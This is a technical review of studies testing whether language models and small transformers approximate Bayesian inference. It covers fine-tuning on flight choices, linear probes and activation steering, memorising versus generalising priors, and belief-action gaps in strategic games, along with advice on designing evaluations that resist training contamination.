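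After each choice, one such procedure subtracts the features of the rejected flight from those of the chosen one, adds the result to a running total and uses the total as the user's weights. In the two-feature example, the first choice gives a total of 0.4 for duration and −0.7 for price, so the procedure recommends the long flight, as the assistant does. The same method would work for hotels, and roughly for products.

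Repeating old evidence would distinguish Bayesian inference from the tally. Suppose the user rejects the long flight for the short one. The Bayesian assistant is left with three possible users, all of whom like short flights. The tally's total for duration is −0.4, so it also favors short flights. If the user then sees the first pair twice more and makes the same choice as before, the assistant's beliefs don't change, because all three remaining users would have chosen that way. The tally rises to +0.4 for duration and starts recommending long flights. Until someone runs a test like this, the transfer to hotels and shopping is good evidence of a reusable way of learning tastes from choices, but weak evidence of Bayesian inference in general.

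The transfer disappears when the tasks have less in common. Li and colleagues trained models on two of their three puzzles and tested them on the third, keeping the answer format the same. The table compares these models with an untrained model and with one trained on the tested puzzle.

| Tested puzzle | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits solved | 0% | 0% | 92% |
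| Best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |
| Attempts to guess the word | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

Training on films and words made the model worse at circuits. The untrained model's questions contained enough information to identify the circuits in 46 per cent of games, compared with only 5 per cent for the trained model. The models still did well on the puzzles they had practised, so the training had worked. The test is demanding, because the three puzzles need quite different calculations and each model had practised only two, but it shows that a small model can learn to imitate Bayesian agents on two problems without learning a method that it can apply to a third.

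In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of training problems. A language model wrote thousands of short stories about sports, healthcare and general topics, along with a probabilistic program for each, and the programs supplied the posteriors used for training. Training on the full posterior worked better than training on its mean. Llama 3 8B also improved on healthcare stories after training on sports alone, although the targets for both came from programs generated the same way.

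On the flight data, Llama's log loss fell from 2.91 to 1.25, but its accuracy rose only from 37.8 to 39.3 per cent. Giving each of the three flights a probability of one third would have produced a log loss of 1.10, which is still better than Llama's. Llama had therefore become less overconfident without learning much about how to infer a user's tastes.

Several controls would help decide between a general skill and a learned procedure:

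- **New users:** train only on users who like cheap flights, then test on users who like expensive ones. The original training included all 624 users.
- **A new likelihood:** tell the model that the user picks at random in three rounds out of ten, or names the flight they like least.
- **A new format:** pose a problem with the same prior and likelihood as a story about something other than shopping or travel.
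- **Other teachers:** give the tally's recommendations as training examples, and check whether the student transfers to hotels equally well.

### When the teacher's assumptions are wrong

A model that imitates an ideal observer may also learn that observer's assumptions. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. Only about 60 per cent of the choices matched the stated preferences. Models trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant were more accurate with these people than the Assistant was. The trained Gemma also outperformed the Assistant when simulated users chose inconsistently in 10 to 60 per cent of rounds.

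The assistant did badly because its likelihood lets a single careless choice permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The assistant is ideal only for users who never make such mistakes. In this case, an evaluator who scored agreement with the assistant would penalize the model for departures that improved its recommendations.

The uniform prior has a drawback too. Most people like cheap flights, and the untrained Gemma's predictions seemed to reflect this. It was right about 60 per cent of the time on simulated users whose preferences matched those people had stated, compared with 37 per cent on the full set. In a test based on people's stated preferences, it was also more accurate at first than the trained version, though it got worse over the rounds while the trained model improved. Training taught Gemma to learn from choices but apparently weakened a useful prior.

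### As Bayesian as its beliefs

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues tested whether each of the same fine-tuned models acts like the Bayesian Assistant, represents the same beliefs, uses those beliefs, and turns them into choices by the right rule. Their main results are for Gemma.

The model trained on guesses agreed with the assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on correct answers. Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to either. When the guess-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice over its third.

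To estimate the models' beliefs, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict the assistant's beliefs from a network's internal activity. After four rounds, the probes' estimates had a KL divergence from the assistant's beliefs of 0.25 for the guess-trained model and 0.40 for the other. A uniform distribution would have had a divergence between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the feature.

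The researchers then changed the models' beliefs. For example, they averaged a network's activity over 500 conversations that strongly suggested a liking for long flights, and blended this average into its activity in other conversations. A model's recommendation should change when the new belief would change the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on the assistant's guesses was right 77 per cent of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. The model trained on correct answers scored 52 per cent, and a model that never changed its answer would score 50.

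In the last test, which the paper's title refers to, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed each model's decoded beliefs into the assistant's decision rule and measured how often the result matched the assistant's recommendation. For the guess-trained model, agreement rose only from 84 to 86 per cent, so the model was already using its beliefs almost as well as the exact rule could. Most of the remaining gap must come from the beliefs themselves. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent, so that model was losing useful information when it turned its beliefs into choices.

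This conclusion depends on how completely the probes recovered the network's beliefs. If they missed some, the exact rule was applied to an incomplete copy, and the model may use its full beliefs less well than it seems to. Llama's results resembled Gemma's, but Qwen's differed. The exact rule improved the guess-trained Qwen model by 7 points and the other Qwen model by 6, and changing the beliefs had almost no effect on Qwen's recommendations.

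Imitating the assistant's answers doesn't seem to have taught Gemma the assistant's procedure, which is to revise its belief after every round. When the researchers blocked connections in the network so that information could flow only in this way, agreement fell from 84 to 56 per cent. When they instead let the network gather evidence from all the rounds at the end, agreement fell only to 68 per cent. Neither restriction fully describes Gemma's method, since both reduced agreement, but the second is closer.

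### Testing a model that may have practised

The flight data are public, and fine-tuning one of these models took about an hour on four processors. Any newer model may have been trained on the task, so a high score on it is no longer good evidence of a general ability. The evaluator has to change the structure of the problem, because a fine-tuned model also does well on new flights and new random numbers.

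A good test moves in steps away from what the model was probably trained on, for example from new flights to new features, a new domain, a new likelihood and finally a different kind of inference. The evaluator should report where the answers stop following Bayes' rule. The evaluator should also write the later steps after the model's release and include some on which the tally fails.

The evaluator can then check the test itself by fine-tuning a small open model on flights alone and giving it every step of the test. A step that this model passes can't distinguish general inference from practice on flights. If it fails a step that the model being evaluated passes, practice on the public flight task is a less likely explanation for that pass, though practice on something closer to that step remains possible.

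A good prior alone can produce a high score, so evaluations should also compare final accuracy with accuracy before the model sees any evidence. A model should learn more from more informative choices. A choice between flights that differ only in price reveals more about the user's price preference than a choice between flights that differ in everything. The untrained Gemma was not sensitive to how informative the choices were. The guess-trained version was, but its accuracy levelled off when the choices were very informative, while the Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect.

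The evaluator should score probabilities separately from choices. Both of Gemma's teachers gave it one recommended flight per round and no probabilities. After training with either teacher, Gemma gave its chosen flight a probability of more than 0.7 on average, so a model that has learned to recommend the right flight may still give poor estimates of how likely it is to be right.

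## Looking for the posterior inside the network

When a language model answers without writing anything first, the only record of how it reached the answer is in its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes between the prompt and the next token. Most language models are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers (2,880 in the open model gpt-oss-20b), and each layer updates the list by adding to the numbers in it. A mechanism called *attention* carries information from one token's list to another's. If the network computes a posterior, these lists should contain some trace of it.

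Researchers can use a model's activations to distinguish methods that produce the same answers, and to tell whether a wrong answer comes from an incorrect posterior or from misuse of a correct one.

### Reading a belief and changing it

Researchers read a quantity such as the posterior from the activations with a *probe*, like those in the previous section. To train one, they run the network on many problems with known posteriors, record the activations, and fit a formula such as

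log odds = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are activations and the fit determines the w's and b. The network itself stays the same. If the formula also works on new problems, the activations contain the information. Researchers usually keep probes linear, because a more powerful predictor could work out the posterior by itself.

Even a linear probe can perform part of the inference itself. In the chip problem, suppose one activation counts red chips and another counts blue ones. A probe with weights of 0.85 and −0.85 will read the log odds perfectly, although the network has only counted chips. A useful control is to train the same kind of predictor on the raw evidence. If that predictor does equally well, the probe's success is little evidence that the network inferred anything.

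A readable posterior may also have no effect on the answer. A network that reports the proportion of red chips might keep counts of both colors, and a probe could find the posterior from those counts even if the network never uses it. Researchers test for use by changing the activations. After eight red chips and four blue ones, the log odds are 3.4. If the network uses what the probe reads, shifting the activations until the probe reads −3.4 should lower the network's answer from 0.97 to 0.03. If the answer doesn't change, the network may not use this quantity, or it may have another copy that the probe missed. A change in the answer could partly come from something else the shift disturbed, so a random shift of the same size is a good comparison.

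### Networks trained on a known prior

Nobody can list everything a commercial language model has seen, but researchers can train a small transformer entirely on data they generate themselves. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, did this in four steps:

1. Draw a task from the prior, such as a smooth curve.
2. Draw some points on the curve and hide the height of one of them.
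3. Adjust the network to give the hidden height more probability.
4. Repeat with a new task.

Training never gives the network a posterior, but the log loss is lowest when the network predicts the posterior predictive, as shown two sections ago. For Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves that allows an exact answer, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match remained close for datasets of up to 2,000 points. In a harder version, properties such as the smoothness of the curves were also unknown, so there was no exact answer for comparison. The network still had a lower log loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times as fast.

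This is amortised inference by design. The prior is fixed in the weights, so changing it requires retraining the network. *Universal priors* (2026) loosens this restriction by training a transformer on data from 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors. The transformer's estimates stayed close to those of an exact Bayesian who doesn't know which prior applies. However, the experiment measured closeness relative to the exact Bayesian's errors, and it used sets of priors that made those errors large.

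### A Bayesian that knows only its training tasks

Suppose a network trains only on draws from a 70:30 bag and a 30:70 bag. The best predictor of this data is a Bayesian whose prior covers only those two bags. It has memorised the bags rather than individual sequences, and it infers which bag produced each new sequence. The table compares this predictor's probability that the next chip is red with that of a Bayesian whose prior treats every proportion as equally likely.

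| Draws so far | Prior on two bags | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 red, 0 blue | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 8 red, 4 blue | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 90 red, 10 blue | 0.70 | 0.89 |

If the last sequence came from a new bag that is 90 per cent red, the two-bag predictor will stay at 0.70 however many chips are drawn, so it will be badly wrong even though it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in the same type of network. Each task was a hidden set of eight weights that turned eight input numbers into one output, with some noise. The network saw up to 16 examples of a task and predicted the next output. The researchers varied how many different tasks appeared in training.

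With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched a Bayesian whose prior covered only those tasks, so it was nearly optimal on them and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it began to behave differently from that Bayesian. The effect of training on more examples of each task changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, more examples made the network more like the Bayesian limited to the training tasks. Above it, they made the network more like a Bayesian whose prior covers every possible set of weights, and its performance on new tasks was close to optimal.

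The title calls this result "non-Bayesian" because the narrow prior would have given a lower training loss. But the network's predictions match those of a Bayesian with a broader prior than its training tasks justified, so whether it counts as Bayesian depends on which prior the evaluator has in mind. Raventós and colleagues also built an observer that blurs each remembered task by the best possible amount, and the network did better than this observer on new tasks, so the broader prior was not just a blurred memory of the training tasks.

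*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of observer the memorising and generalising predictors. It reports networks resembling each in three kinds of task, including predicting draws from urns of coloured balls. As in the earlier study, networks trained on more urns generalised. With an intermediate number of urns, networks started closer to the generalising predictor but became memorisers as training continued. A network could therefore pass a test on new urns halfway through training and fail it at the end.

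They explain the change as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training data better, but it is more complex because the network has to store every urn. Suppose, to simplify, that storing the urns adds a penalty equivalent to 1,000 nats of log loss and that knowing them reduces the loss by 0.01 nats per training sequence. Memorising then becomes the better option after 100,000 sequences. With twice as many urns, the penalty doubles. The reduction per sequence also shrinks, because the stored urns cover the range more densely and knowing them exactly matters less. The switch should therefore take more than twice as long, and the time it took did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

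A formula based on this trade-off treats each prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors. With three fitted parameters, and without using the activations, it predicted the networks' probabilities almost perfectly, even under conditions not used for fitting.

Raventós and colleagues trained small networks above the threshold for two million steps, saw no return to memorising, and concluded that these networks learn in a fundamentally different way. But on Wurgaft and colleagues' account, the networks might return to memorising if trained for longer.

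### Tasks too large to memorise

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tasks that are impractical to memorise. In one test, each sequence uses a new one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so the network has to use the pairs it has seen so far in the sequence. If three outputs remain unused, each has a 1/3 probability of being paired with the next new input.

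A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the *entropy* of the correct answer, a measure of its uncertainty, to within 0.003 bits on average. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so the researchers also compared the full distributions and found an average total variation distance of 0.027 for inputs the network had not yet seen in the sequence. That match is very close, but less exact than the entropy result suggests. The task is also an easy test of inference, because crossing out the used outputs and spreading the probability evenly over the rest gives the perfect answer.

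Their other main test requires real weighing of evidence. It uses hidden Markov models, like those of Xie and colleagues, and the start of each sequence specifies the probabilities. Take a simplified version with two states, where the state stays the same with probability 0.9. An observer who gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 must first allow for a possible change:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

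If the next symbol has probability 0.5 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, the posterior is

0.74 × 0.5 ÷ (0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.1) = 0.93

With five states and five symbols, the transformer's average error in entropy was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. It rose to 0.013 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. A network of equal size without attention was off by about 0.4 bits at every length. Renaming the hidden states, which should not affect the answer, made no difference to the transformer.

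Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth in error as strong evidence that the network learned a general step-by-step procedure. The smooth growth is good evidence against a procedure that works only up to step 20. But the error at 50 steps is nearly 400 times the error at 20, so the procedure isn't fully general. The near-perfect figure depends on tuning, since they trained a transformer of almost the same size to compare designs and its error was 0.049 bits.

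To find the mechanism, they removed layers one at a time. Removing any one of them increased the error more than tenfold, and one part of the first layer's attention was especially important. Activations in the last layers lay along a curve ordered by how uncertain the correct answer was. They propose that the first layer sets up the hypotheses, the middle layers eliminate some of them, and the last layers refine the probabilities. This proposal fits the measurements, but removing a layer would damage almost any computation, so the larger error is weak evidence for these particular stages.

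Mamba, a network without attention, had an error of only 0.024 bits on the hidden-state task. It keeps a running summary of the sequence, and its activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Close agreement with the posterior therefore doesn't show which mechanism a network uses, even when the network is small enough to analyze in detail.

### A trace of uncertainty in language models

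In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) also looked for similar patterns in general language models. They gave models up to eight examples such as "happy is positive" or "sad is negative", followed by another word to label. They computed a Bayesian reference answer from the labels alone. This answer ignores what the words mean, so a model that uses the meaning of "happy" may be right to depart from it.

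In four of five models, the position of last-layer activations along their main direction of variation correlated with the uncertainty of the Bayesian answer at about 0.65 to 0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses, the correlation was 0.03. Shuffling the labels largely removed the pattern, so prompt length alone doesn't explain it.

The researchers then removed the relevant direction from Pythia-410M, a small open model, at five layers at once. This changed the match between the model's uncertainty and the Bayesian answer by less than 1 per cent. They conclude that the direction is a trace of the inference and does not carry it out. That is plausible, but the test was weak because the direction had only a small correlation with the model's uncertainty to begin with (0.27, falling to 0.07 after the removal).

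### Activations in the button game

Guiomar and colleagues probed gpt-oss-20b while it played their game with four buttons, one of them biased towards red. They recorded 50 games at low reasoning effort and 50 at high effort, and averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the model's reasoning in each round. Linear probes explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in which button the model chose. A probe trained at one effort level failed almost completely at the other.

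These probes decode the model's choice, not its posterior. The model may also have written down which button it prefers by the end of its reasoning, so the probes could partly be detecting that text.

The researchers also followed the activations through one game, in which the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. At high effort, the activations stayed close to their average for C at first, moved away in round 12, and settled near the average for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the average for C throughout. The formula fitted to the model's choices had predicted this difference, because the fit showed the model giving too much weight to early evidence at low effort.

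The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single game, and the researchers describe it as correlational. We would also expect some agreement, because the formula describes the model's choices and the probes had already shown that the activations contain those choices. A probe for the posterior would be more informative on rounds where the most probable button was unavailable, because the choice then differs from the leading hypothesis.

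### Internal and stated beliefs in strategic games

The most thorough of these studies of language models compares beliefs read by probes with beliefs that the models state. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three kinds of game:

- **A repeated game with two actions.** The opponent chooses between them with hidden probabilities.
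- **A version of poker.** The model has to infer another player's card from the betting.
- **The Chameleon.** All players but one know a secret word. They give clues and try to identify the player who doesn't know it.

The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose an action. They were more accurate than the model's stated beliefs for four of the five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder readout instead of a trained probe.

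They also ran the control with raw evidence, giving a linear predictor only the game information stated in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. But it stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by abandoning alone. This suggests that the network had done part of the computation needed to identify those two quantities.

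A probe can be more accurate than a model's stated answers even if the model has no private beliefs at odds with them. The probe trains on many games with the right answers, so it can learn to correct the network's consistent errors. If a model's internal estimate were always 0.2 too high, the probe would learn to subtract 0.2, while the stated answer might keep the error. Sobotka and colleagues accordingly define an internal belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can read when the model acts.

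To study updating, they computed the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between actual and correct changes in log odds, at each stage of a game. Early on, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones. But the coefficient for the internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action game, and by the third turn of the other two games. The slope, which measures the size of the updates relative to the correct ones, started near 1 for Llama in the two-action game and then fell below it, so late evidence moved the internal belief too little.

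An ideal observer gives every round the same weight. If one type of opponent plays A 70 per cent of the time and the other plays it 30 per cent of the time, each A adds 0.85 to the log odds, in round 2 and in round 15 alike. A network that tracks the proportion of A's would make smaller updates in later rounds. One more A raises the proportion from 0.50 to 0.67 after two rounds, but only to 0.53 after fourteen. If the probe's readings are somewhat noisy, these shrinking updates would lower the correlation as well as the slope. Comparing the internal beliefs with both the running proportion and the posterior would show whether this explains the decline.

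The researchers then shifted the activations along the direction that the probe reads. In about 70 per cent of trials of the two-action game, this moved the models' choices towards those they made when the new belief was true, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was close to chance. The belief that the probe reads therefore influences the models' actions only weakly. Alternatively, the models may rely on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

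The models also played worse than their internal beliefs allowed. Picking the best action given the probe's reading would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 per cent of the two-action games. This figure overstates the problem, because even a model that gives the better action a probability of 0.99 counts as losing some payoff. Measured by average payoff, Llama's play achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on the probe's reading would have gained 96 per cent of the remainder.

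Part of the reason is a bias toward action A that is unrelated to the models' beliefs. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. The guess-trained Gemma in the previous section acted on its beliefs almost as well as the exact decision rule could, so a weak link between belief and action is not a fixed property of language models. The gap is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers could test only through its stated beliefs, the gap nearly disappeared in games with two actions but was larger in games with three.

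### From small networks to language models

The small networks show that a transformer can learn to compute a nearly exact posterior just by predicting data. This answers the objection that training on prediction could never produce inference, but it doesn't show that a general language model has learned the same thing. A small network uses all its parameters for one kind of problem, and researchers train and test it on data from the same process. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* compared the two kinds of model directly, and its small trained network came far closer to the exact answers than the large commercial models did.

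Agarwal and colleagues argue that a model that can't match a known posterior in such a test can't do so in natural language either. That seems too strong, because a language model might do badly with strings of arbitrary symbols and still weigh evidence well on familiar subjects.

The finding about narrow and broad priors is more likely to carry over, because it concerns what training rewards. A language model may have a broad prior for coins, which its training text covers in many variations, and a narrow one for rarer problems. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them, so nobody can predict from the training data which problems will have a broad prior and which a narrow one. An evaluator can find out by testing the model on unusual values. If its predictions for a coin that lands heads 83 per cent of the time settle at 75 per cent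 after hundreds of flips, the model is probably choosing among familiar coins.

Internal evidence is most useful for finding the cause of a failure. Suppose a model answers 9 per cent to the medical problem when the stated base rate is 30 per cent. If a probe reads the correct posterior, 0.81, from its activations, the model has the information it needs and the fault is in how it produces the answer. If the probe reads 0.09, the model probably never used the stated base rate. These faults need different remedies, and the answer alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

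Unlike behavioural tests, probing requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models. It also requires enough problems with known answers to train the probe. A probe can find a good posterior in a model whose answers are bad, which doesn't help someone who relies on those answers.

The two kinds of test work best together. Raising the base rate in the medical problem from 1 to 30 per cent should add 3.75 to the log odds. The evaluator can check that both the answer and the probe's reading change by this amount. The evaluator can then change the activations to restore the old reading, without changing the prompt. If the answer returns from 81 to 9 per cent, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the model is using the quantity the probe reads.
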